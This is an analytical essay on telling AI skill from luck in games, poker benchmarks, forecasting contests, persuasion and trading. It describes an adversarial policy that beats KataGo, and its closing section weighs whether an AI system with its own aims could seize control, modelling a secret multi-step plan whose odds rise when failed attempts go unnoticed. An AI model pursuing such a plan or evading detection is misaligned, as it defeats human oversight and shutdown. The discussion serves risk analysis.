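Stratego is a board game without dice in which players hide the identities of their pieces, so luck comes from guessing what the opponent has. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat the most decorated human player of all time "by a large margin". A related program beat three multi-time world champions at Barrage Stratego, a variant of the game. When the margin is large, a few games are enough to identify the stronger player. For example, a program that wins four games in five has a 99 percent chance of winning the majority of 13.

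The strategy game Generals.io also hides information, because players can't see most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. The first result is 7.6 standard errors from an even score, which leaves no real doubt that the program is stronger than that opponent. The second is only two standard errors away, so on its own it would be weak evidence. The program also came first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the game's public ladder. But it lost about a quarter of its games against the first opponent, which suggests a lead of about 180 Elo points, far less than chess programs have over the best humans.

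### Language models at poker

Libratus and Pluribus could only play poker. Since 2025, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models, and the number of hands varies widely between tests. Burch and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, which gives a win rate in bb/100 a standard error of about 1,300 ÷ √*n* after *n* hands.

The smallest test, in *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (2026), had nine models each play 100 hands against Slumbot, a strong older poker program. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, won 279 big blinds per 100 hands, while GPT-5 won 12. Qwen's win rate is more than fifty times a strong professional's. But the standard error over 100 hands is about 130, and the nine results have a standard deviation of about 150. By the subtraction method used for league tables, luck explains roughly three-quarters of the variance. With only nine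 results, the rest could also be chance, so the test gives no usable ranking.

PokerBattle, a 2025 online tournament between nine language models, had about 3,800 hands per model, which gives a standard error of 21 big blinds per 100 hands. That sample is large enough to identify a terrible player but too small to rank good ones.

Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, had each model play 5,000 hands against the company's own program and adjusted the results with AIVAT. After adjustment, the best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 16.0 bb/100, with a standard error of 3.0. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 finished ahead in chips, by 29 and 21 bb/100, but after adjustment they had lost 17.8 and 20.4. Without the adjustment, readers might have concluded that two language models had beaten one of the strongest poker programs.

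The results clearly show that all the models were worse than the program, but not which model was best. First and fifth place were only 6.2 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100) apart, about one standard error of that difference. GPT-4 lost 136 bb/100 and GPT-5.3 only 16, so the improvement over time is much larger than the noise.

*PokerSkill* (2026) gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 a written library of poker skills and tested them against the same program. Each model played at least 5,000 hands, scored with AIVAT. If the standard errors were similar to those of the best models in the earlier test, a difference of 5 bb/100, which is a strong professional's whole edge, would be too small to detect.

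In the largest test, Kaggle's *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten models played each other for 20,000 hands per pair, or 180,000 per model. Each pair played every sequence of 100 deals twice, swapping seats the second time, so that each model played both sides of the same cards.

| Test | Hands per model | Approximate standard error (bb/100) | Smallest gap between two models that stands out |
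|---|---|---|---|
| *Implicit Strategic Optimization* | 100 | 130 | 370 |
| PokerBattle | 3,800 | 21 | 60 |
| Provost and colleagues (best five models) | 5,000, with AIVAT | 3 to 5 | 9 to 15 |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | 180,000, mirrored | 3 or less | 9 or less |

The last column is two standard errors of the difference between two models. In Game Arena, GPT-5.2 won 46.6 bb/100, 17 more than the runner-up, o3, so its first place is secure. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, and its last place is also secure. But o3 led third-placed Grok 4 by only 2.6, and Claude Opus 4.5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.8. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues acknowledge that the ranges for the two Claude models overlap, as do those for three of the bottom four models.

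Even after 180,000 hands, a model's result measures only how it plays against the other nine models. GPT-5 mini's losses equal about two-thirds of the six winning models' combined gains, so the ranking partly reflects how well each model exploited one weak player. Grok 4 won 90 percent of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. In the test by Provost and colleagues, where the opponent was much stronger, Grok 4 lost 60 bb/100, about as much as a player who always folds. The two tests used different prompts and stack sizes, so the stronger opponent may not explain the whole difference. Results don't always carry over between games either. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first at chess in Game Arena and eighth at poker.

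### Weak opponents and opponents without time to adapt

The program in *DeepStack* (2017) beat 33 professionals by 49.2 bb/100 in chips and 48.6 after the AIVAT adjustment, more than three times Libratus's edge. The adjustment shrank the standard error, putting the estimate more than twenty standard errors above zero instead of about four, so luck can't explain the win. But Brown and Sandholm point out that these professionals didn't specialise in the two-player game, which may be why the edge was so large. Only 11 of the 33 completed the 3,000 hands requested, and the best of those 11 was losing by an estimated 7 bb/100, too little to rule out luck. More hands against the same people would have measured the edge more precisely, but wouldn't have shown how the program would do against specialists.

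A program's early win rate can also overstate its lasting advantage, because humans may not yet have learned how to play against it. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that humans learned to beat them with more experience.

A two-player poker program can protect itself by playing close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. If the players take turns in each seat, a player using such a strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Libratus aimed to play this way, and each night it also worked out better replies to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most. The guarantee doesn't hold for six-player poker, which Pluribus played, so the evidence that Pluribus was hard to exploit has to come from its results. It never changed its strategy,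 and its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals didn't find a weakness, but they had only 10,000 hands to look for one.

Provost and colleagues think language models are probably easy to exploit, because their bets depend too predictably on their cards. Their test can't measure this, since GTO Wizard's program doesn't adjust to particular opponents. An opponent who did adjust might win more than 16 big blinds per 100 hands from GPT-5.3.

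### Exploitable faults in Go programs

Go has no element of chance, and programs have been stronger than the best humans at it for years. Even so, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It wins by luring KataGo into leaving a closed loop of stones undefended, then capturing the stones. The attack works even when KataGo searches up to ten million positions per move. A member of the research team who plays Go well learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

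KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions from such attacks, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained attacker still won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version. The lead developer added more training positions in February 2024, and another attacker then won 56 percent against the May 2024 version, which was searching about 65,000 positions per move. These win rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the defence made the attack harder but did not remove the fault.

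The same attack keeps working, so these losses aren't noise. They are an extreme case of the non-transitivity that a single rating can't capture, since the attacker beats KataGo without being better at Go in general. A program's win rate against ordinary opponents therefore sets no limit on how often it will lose to someone who has studied it. More games against ordinary opponents won't reveal the fault, because those opponents rarely create the positions that trigger it. A better test is to give skilled players the program's past games and plenty of time to practise against it, or to train a second program solely to beat it.

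## Checking AI forecasting and persuasion for a ceiling

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Both predictions imply a skill ceiling so low that trained people have almost reached it.

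Narayanan and Kapoor think machines beat people at chess mainly because people are slow. Most real tasks don't need rapid calculation, and when one does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow tools for the fast part. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which remains because the events themselves are partly random. They admit their prediction is hard to make precise, because people also have small weaknesses that a machine could avoid, such as poorly calibrated probabilities or limited patience.

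### The part of an error that skill can remove

For a single yes-or-no forecast, the Brier score is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a 30 percent chance, given everything anyone could know. A forecast of 0.3 scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, or 0.21 on average. A forecast of 0.4 averages 0.22. In general, if the true chance is *c*,

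expected score = *c* × (1 − *c*) + (forecast − *c*)²

Skill can reduce only the second term, which is 0.01 for the worse forecaster here. The other 0.21 is irreducible error. Luck in the outcomes also makes the difference between the two forecasters hard to detect. They would need to answer about 340 independent questions of this kind before a gap of 0.01 reached two standard errors.

Nobody knows *c* in practice, and it depends on what information a forecaster could obtain. If a new poll raises the chance of the event from 30 to 90 percent, the irreducible error falls from 0.21 to 0.09. A forecaster who finds evidence that others miss can therefore beat what looked like the limit. Some limits are firmer. For example, weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best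 human forecasters* (September 2026).

### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the main public benchmark comparing AI systems with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The benchmark's questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so, as Epoch AI points out, the answers can't be in a model's training data.

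Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction platforms where people bet on or forecast real events. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

AI systems and superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out the method for market questions from the published code. The program takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 0.8 and the event happened, the market scored 0.04. A forecaster who said 0.9 scored 0.01, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market.

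The institute then adds back the average difficulty and converts the result to a "Brier Index", (1 − √score) × 100. Always forecasting 50 percent gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100. The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved.

### From a clear gap to likely parity

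*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that superforecasters were more accurate than GPT-4.5 in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101. A straight-line trend projected that the two would reach parity in November 2026, with a 95 percent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Earlier claims of parity came mostly from backtests, in which a system forecasts events that have already happened. Backtests are weak evidence because the answers can leak in through training data or web searches. In one backtest of 177 questions, the AI system scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952, where lower is better. But the researchers had recalibrated the system's probabilities after the fact, and not the crowd's. Without that step, the AI scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

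In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. By July, a system from the startup Cassi AI was in the lead. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

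The Forecasting Research Institute tested each leading system against the assumption that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The *p*-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for xAI's systems and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. Cassi's result doesn't show that it is as accurate as the superforecasters, because a test with few questions can miss a real difference.

On the market questions, the 95 percent ranges that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.009 for the superforecasters' adjusted score and about the same for Cassi's. The standard error of the difference is therefore about 0.012, so a gap smaller than roughly 0.025 could be luck. The superforecasters' April lead, 80.3 to 75.8, was a Brier gap of about 0.020. If the leading system in April had a similar margin of error, that lead could have been luck too.

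The published index also drifts over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. Dominus traced the fall to a 37 percent rise in the average difficulty of market questions. The institute adds that average back before converting scores to the index, so adjusted scores are better for tracking the gap over time.

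### Whether anybody beats the market

Market prices are harder to beat than other forecasters because they already combine what many people know. Dominus compared 527 entries on ForecastBench with the market, and 442 did significantly worse. After a correction for running 527 tests, none did significantly better. Before the correction, two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, looked better than the market, but luck alone would produce about two among the 90 or so entries whose true edge could be zero. Telling skilled funds from lucky ones poses the same difficulty.

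Dominus thinks Cassi and the superforecasters deserve separate tests, because other people had named them before he ran his analysis. Cassi's result has a *p*-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters' has one of 0.017. His argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were in the comparison from the beginning. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it was at the top of the leaderboard. Testing a winner on largely the same results that put it on top makes it easier to mistake luck for skill.

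The finding is also easy to overstate, because forecasters saw the market price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the adjusted score compares them with the price on the due date, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843). A forecaster that submitted the price it was shown would have an index of about 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 69 did better than that, although some may have looked up the later price.

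Copying the price explains many of the scores. The institute's own models had a median index of 51.5 when given no price, barely better than always forecasting 50 percent. With the price in the prompt, they reached 68.1, still worse than submitting the price unchanged.

### Objections to the human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (July 2026). The company objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores come from one exercise in 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone with little chance to revise, although research on superforecasting finds that teams beat individuals. The company adds that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, resemble dataset questions.

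The point about teams matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is specifically about teams. An AI system that matches people working alone may or may not match a team. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that comparing one language model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters is unfair because a crowd is usually more accurate than its members. That objection is weaker for Cassi, which combines several models.

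In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for the autumn, along with questions that ask for a range of values instead of a yes or no. New forecasts would remove the problem of the old baseline. Good Judgment goes further in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, inviting AI companies to a contest in which both sides answer the same questions at the same time, under the same rules.

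### Contests on the same questions

Metaculus already runs something close to that contest. Its Pros are forecasters chosen for their records on the site, and Good Judgment doesn't regard them as equivalent to its own superforecasters. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the design for early 2026:

1. Ten Pros forecast 99 questions over three days each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.
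2. AI systems, or bots, answered the same questions just before they closed, without seeing the Pros' forecasts.
3. Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on 198 other questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't decide who was on the team.
4. It combined each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and scored every question as 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability) for the outcome that occurred.

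A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the true outcome an 80 percent chance, the bots typically gave it about 65 percent. A score of −1.25 means the bots typically gave it about 79 percent. The summer 2026 scores come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
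| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The last range is calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. The Pros were clearly better in three of the first four seasons, but there was no detectable gap in the last two. If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, establishing it with as much noise as in the spring would take about 870 questions, or nearly nine seasons.

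Bots also rose in the individual rankings. When Metaculus ranked bots and Pros together, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six, including the top four, in summer. These results are the strongest evidence against a large human lead, because they use new human forecasts and a human team that could discuss its answers. But all the questions resolve within months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasting over years.

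### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal tournament open to people and bots, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of such a win at 15 percent.

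One win is weak evidence, as it is in a golf tournament. The cup has only about fifty questions, hundreds of people enter, and the best forecasters in the world may not be among them. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander compared the spring cup with the standings partway through the summer one, which allows a rough test of persistence. Two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again. In spring, 54 entrants had answered most of the questions. If each top ten were drawn at random from a group of that size, about two would repeat, and four or more would do so about one time in thirteen. The result suggests some skill, but it doesn't show whether bots have more of it than people.

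Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* treats the tournaments as exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests. Its author, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, doubted a year earlier that AI systems were close to skilled forecasters but now thinks they are.

### Why parity doesn't show a ceiling

If AI forecasters improve steadily, they must pass through human level at some point, and their scores will then look the same as if they had reached a limit. Parity in 2026 therefore fits both Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction and the view that AI will go far beyond people. Alexander proposes watching whether scores flatten near the level of the best people, which would support the prediction, or keep rising, which would refute it. He expects to have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer within two.

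A year is about the right length for this check, as the Metaculus contest shows. Frontier models had been gaining roughly 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's own scale. If the bot team gained on the Pros at the same rate, it would improve by 3.6 points over a four-month season. Between spring and summer 2026 it improved by 1.0, but the standard error of that change was about 3.6 points, so the result fits both a plateau and an unbroken trend. Over a year, the trend would produce a gain of about 11 points, more than three standard errors even with the summer's noise. Several seasons of gains near zero, while the same models continued to improve at other tasks, would be evidence of levelling off.

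A plateau could still have causes other than irreducible error. The bots might all depend on the same news sources, or the human forecasters might be improving too. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites a trial with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved people's forecasts by 24 to 28 percent. If the Pros improve by using the same models as the bots, the gap can stay at zero while both keep getting better. Tracking the Pros' scores against the market as well as the bots would reveal this.

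Another test is to average the human and AI forecasts. Suppose an event's true chance is 30 percent, and the human team forecasts 0.4 while the bots forecast 0.2. Each has an expected Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better, but the average of their forecasts is 0.3, which has an expected score of 0.21. If the combined forecast reliably beats both sides, neither was at the ceiling. If it doesn't, both may be close to the ceiling, or they may be making the same mistake, as they would if both copied the market price. If they are copying, both sides' forecasts will stay close to the price even on questions where the price turns out to be badly wrong.

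By this test, no single bot has reached the ceiling. In spring 2026, a team of the top two bots did better than the best bot alone. Adding weaker bots eventually lowered the team's score, and by summer a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros. Agreement between forecasters is less informative, because they may agree as a result of reading the same evidence, and a shared estimate can be wrong. For example, Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that common colds would halve by 2040 and got 7 and 8.8 percent, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

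AI forecasters also have fixable faults. *Telling the Future* mentions that the programs can't read some web pages and make mistakes in applying probability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI could plateau on ordinary questions and still improve on conditional ones.

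The choice of questions affects how soon a plateau appears. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so there was little room to improve. Dominus found that forecasters did best relative to the market where its price was closest to 50 percent. A ceiling test should report questions priced near 50 percent separately, because a flat overall average could hide continued progress on them.

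### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion concerns getting people to act against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise tests that only ask whether a person believes a claim after talking to an AI system, since people lose nothing by changing their minds. They also discount tests in which people donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, is evidence against a human ceiling in ordinary persuasion. The researchers found that AI systems out-persuaded champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The canvassers were therefore not close to the limit of what could be raised under those conditions.

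Whether the result refutes the prediction depends on what counts as acting against one's interest. Giving away money has a cost, unlike agreeing with a claim, but the donor may be glad to have given it. A stronger test would measure whether people make choices they had said beforehand they wanted to avoid, or choices they later regret. Researchers could run this test ethically by using small sums and repaying them in full afterwards.

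Canvassers usually work face to face or by telephone, so a study that has them type messages instead keeps them from using part of their skill. A comparison with an AI system is fairest when each side uses the medium in which its real audience would encounter it. The ratio between their success rates also doesn't show how many people are persuaded. If a canvasser persuades 2 people in 100 and an AI system persuades 6, the system is three times as effective but still fails to persuade 94.

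### A trading contest over two and a half weeks

Short trading contests between language models are a poor test of skill, as the calculation for fund managers suggests. In autumn 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, where six models each traded cryptocurrency derivatives with $10,000 of real money for about 17 days. Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent and DeepSeek V3.1 about 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 lost roughly 31, 45, 57 and 63 percent, respectively.

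We can apply the subtraction method to the six results, which have a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. Derivatives can magnify gains and losses, so suppose an account's value typically moved by 8 percent a day. Over 17 days, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 8 × √17 = 33 points, enough to account for the entire spread. If the typical daily move was 4 percent, luck's standard deviation would be 16.5 points and skill would account for about 73 percent of the variance. The daily account values would show which figure is closer.

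Even then, six results can't support a ranking. Qwen3 Max beat DeepSeek by 17 points, or about one point a day. If each account moves 8 percent a day, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11 points a day, so it would take around 500 days for an edge of one point a day to reach two standard errors. The accounts also traded the same few coins, so their results may depend on one or two shared bets about whether prices would rise. A simple check is to run several copies of each model. If copies of the same model finish as far apart as different models do, the ranking reflects luck.

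Some parts of a loss can be measured without a long record. Fees are known for every trade, so it takes only days to see that a model is losing money by trading too often.

One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, the Hindustan Times reports. With fair bets, the chance of multiplying a stake by 55,000 is at most 1 in 55,000, whatever the strategy. Those odds would seem to rule out luck for a trader named in advance, but this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If several hundred thousand people had tried the same thing, luck could have produced a few such winners, though only through runs of very large bets. A record of thousands of small, independent bets, none risking much of the account, would therefore be strong evidence of skill.

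## Judging an AI advantage in open-ended conflict

When Metaculus compares bots with Pros, both sides answer the same questions, and the answers are known within months. Two companies fighting over a market, or two armies fighting over territory, choose their own moves, change the rules when they can, and may meet only once. Nobody has a long record of AI systems fighting people in conflicts like these, so we can't measure the skill gap or the noise as we can in poker. Most of the evidence consists of arguments and analogies.

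The arguments mainly concern an extreme case in which an AI system with its own aims tries to take control from humanity. Most of them apply equally to an AI system that runs a company and competes with human chief executives.

### Why noise might blunt a large gap

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI will surpass people at programming, hacking and parts of science, but they doubt that this would let an AI system win a long struggle against humanity. They expect AI to have a large advantage at work like bridge design, which other people can judge on its merits before anyone builds the bridge. They expect a small advantage at strategy, such as a company's ten-year plan, which nobody can judge with confidence until the company has followed it.

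Barak and Edelman's main reason is that extra information processing helps less the further ahead one predicts. Advanced weather models easily beat simple rules for tomorrow's forecast, but their errors grow with each extra day. After about 10 days, the models do worse than a forecaster who just looks up the usual weather for that place, according to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). Barak and Edelman expect economies and politics to behave similarly, because large numbers of people react to one another in ways that are hard to predict.

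A longer horizon therefore acts like more additive noise. If the noise grows tenfold and the skill gap stays the same, a gap of 5σ becomes 0.5σ, and the stronger side wins 64 percent of contests instead of almost all of them.

Barak and Edelman also think that most discussions compare AI with the wrong rival, because an AI system that seeks control would face people who use their own AI systems to write software, design machines and analyse decisions. They imagine two companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other with AI in every role. The AI chief executive could gain an edge by finding strategies too complicated for anyone to explain, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of what will happen many moves later. But such a plan only works if the other side's replies are predictable. When surprises are common, it is likely to go wrong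 early, and a simpler plan that an adviser can explain to the human chief executive may do almost as well.

For evidence, they turn to the test scores of Swedish men at their army entrance examinations, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to later occupations:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
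| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if fast processing of information were the key to leading a company, chief executives would score in the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Instead, they score lower than doctors, although the heads of large companies earn three times as much. Barak and Edelman think companies are unlikely to pay so much and still overlook better candidates.

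A trade-off between intelligence and other useful qualities, such as charisma, could also explain the Swedish figures, as AI Impacts points out in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). Suppose twelve unrelated qualities count equally towards success as a chief executive, and companies choose people who are three standard deviations above the mean on the total. Those people will average 3 ÷ √12 = 0.87 standard deviations above the mean on each quality, almost exactly the figure for the heads of large companies. Intelligence would still matter. If the same sum held far outside the human range, ten extra standard deviations of intelligence would add 10 ÷ √12 = 2.9 standard deviations to the total, nearly the three that separate the chosen executives from the average person.

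The scores also rise with company size, which suggests that ability helps chief executives at least a little. The data are therefore weak evidence about a competitor far more capable than any person.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculates how fast prediction fails in a chaotic system, one in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. He imagines three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. A ball bounces between them, and the calculation follows two paths that it might take:

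1. The two paths start out parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart.
2. Because the disk is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d* ÷ *R*.
3. The ball leaves the disk at the angle at which it arrived, so the directions of the two paths now differ by at least 2*d* ÷ *R*.
4. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, the paths are at least 2*L* ÷ *R* = 5 times as far apart as before.

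An initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows about 244 million times (5¹²) in twelve bounces and reaches 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk can miss it. Knowing the starting position more precisely would not help, because quantum physics would then make the ball's speed less certain. Heninger concludes that no intelligence can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces.

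The calculation also shows that each fivefold improvement in the equipment's precision makes one more bounce predictable. Heninger and Johnson call this a logarithmic return, and it holds for chaotic systems in general.

### Why a large gap might survive

Even when a limit on prediction applies to both sides, the stronger side can still have an advantage. Suppose one pinball player knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre and another knows it to the width of an atom. The first player's error exceeds the radius of a disk on the fourth bounce, and the second player's on the twelfth. As Heninger's argument implies, a million times the precision adds only eight bounces. But if the two players bet on where the ball would be after six bounces, the more precise one would win nearly every time. After twelve, both would be guessing. The calculation gives the limit on the best player's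 predictions, but the outcome of a contest also depends on how much worse the other player's predictions are.

Critics of the argument from chaos add that it would apply to people as well. People can't predict one another, or the weather a month ahead, yet they have travelled to the Moon and live through the winter in Antarctica. They did this by finding the predictable parts of the world and building things that work in any weather. Anyone arguing that AI couldn't go much further would also have to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Nobody has shown this, and the fact that new technology keeps arriving is some evidence against it. The objection is weaker against Barak and Edelman, who claim only that the AI's advantage would be small, than against someone who thinks chaos makes superhuman strategy impossible.

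The critics' most important point is that control can replace prediction. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the table by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits skill, because players have to work around it. His critics draw the opposite conclusion, because high scores never depended on predicting twelve bounces.

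Frequent correction makes an unpredictable process manageable, even without better predictions. Suppose currents push a ship about 1 km off course every hour, each time in a random direction. If the crew sets a course and never checks it, the ship will typically be 10 km off after 100 hours, because random pushes add up with the square root of their number. If the crew checks its position and corrects the course every four hours, the error stays around 2 km however long the voyage lasts, and with hourly corrections it stays around 1 km.

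The economists Millner and Heyen (2021) studied this trade-off in *Prediction*, using a mathematical model of somebody who keeps adjusting to a changing environment. They found that short-range predictions can matter more than long-range ones, even if adjusting is expensive and the distant future is very uncertain. The American Economic Association's summary contrasts this with a farmer, who has to choose a crop at the start of the season and can't change it if the weather is bad. A planner who can revise a decision every year depends much less on long-range forecasts.

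This is a strong reply to the argument from weather, but it assumes that the planner can see what is happening and act on it. In a conflict, the opponent will try to prevent both. If an enemy jams the ship's instruments for 25 hours, the error grows to about 5 km. A less clever opponent who reacts more often may also cancel out a cleverer one's moves.

AI Impacts agrees that extra intelligence brings smaller gains in a chaotic system. It disagrees that the best possible performance is therefore easy to reach, because finding good rules of thumb and learning to use them is difficult. It also thinks that time alone is the wrong measure, since some systems become unpredictable much sooner than others. It concludes that Barak and Edelman's argument suggests a smaller difference in skill than one might expect, but doesn't show that the difference is close to zero. It doubts that people with narrow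 AI tools could compete with a superintelligent system, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

AI Impacts doesn't estimate the remaining difference, and a smaller difference can still lead to very different outcomes. If a gap of 10σ shrinks to 3σ, the stronger side still wins nearly every contest, but if it shrinks to half a σ, the stronger side is only a modest favourite.

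### What the outcome depends on

Barak and Edelman's example of two companies helps show where the two sides disagree. Suppose the companies compete for ten years, and the one with an AI chief executive has a 55 percent chance of coming out ahead on each decision.

In a ten-year rivalry that depends on a single bet, such as which technology to build a factory for, the AI has a 55 percent chance of winning. If the rivalry instead depends on who does better in the majority of 120 monthly decisions, the AI's chance is 86 percent. The comparison with weather forecasting fits the single bet, because a forecaster who looks a month ahead gets no chance to revise. The 86 percent figure holds only if the results of the decisions are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because the same recession affects many of them, the 120 decisions are equivalent to about nine independent ones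 and the chance falls to about 62 percent.

A war, or an attempt to seize control, may end after one decisive contest, so it matters whether the loser can recover. Suppose an AI system has a secret plan with 20 steps and a 90 percent chance of success at each. Its chance of completing the plan on the first attempt is 12 percent. If its failures go unnoticed and it can start again every month, its chance of succeeding within a year is 79 percent. If each failed attempt carries an even chance that people discover the plan and shut the system down, its chance falls to 22 percent. Raising the success rate at each step to 95 percent would increase that to 53 percent, even with that risk of discovery, so skill still matters, but people's ability to notice failures matters about as much. The example treats the steps as independent, but in reality a system that learns from a failed attempt will do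 better the next time, and people who have caught one attempt will watch more closely.

The kind of noise also matters. Suppose a storm sinks 20 ships from one of two fleets, chosen by chance. If the fleets have 100 and 90 ships, the storm can put the smaller one ahead. If the larger fleet had 1,000 ships, it would still be far ahead after losing 20. This storm is additive noise, which a large enough lead can overcome. If the storm always sank one whole fleet instead, it would be coin-flip noise, and no number of ships would help. Both storms are equally hard to forecast, so we can't tell which kind of noise we face from unpredictability alone. As in games, we have to look at the results of lopsided conflicts. Even against coin-flip noise, a capable side may be able to avoid the storm by staying in port during the storm season, much as the pinball professionals avoid the disks.

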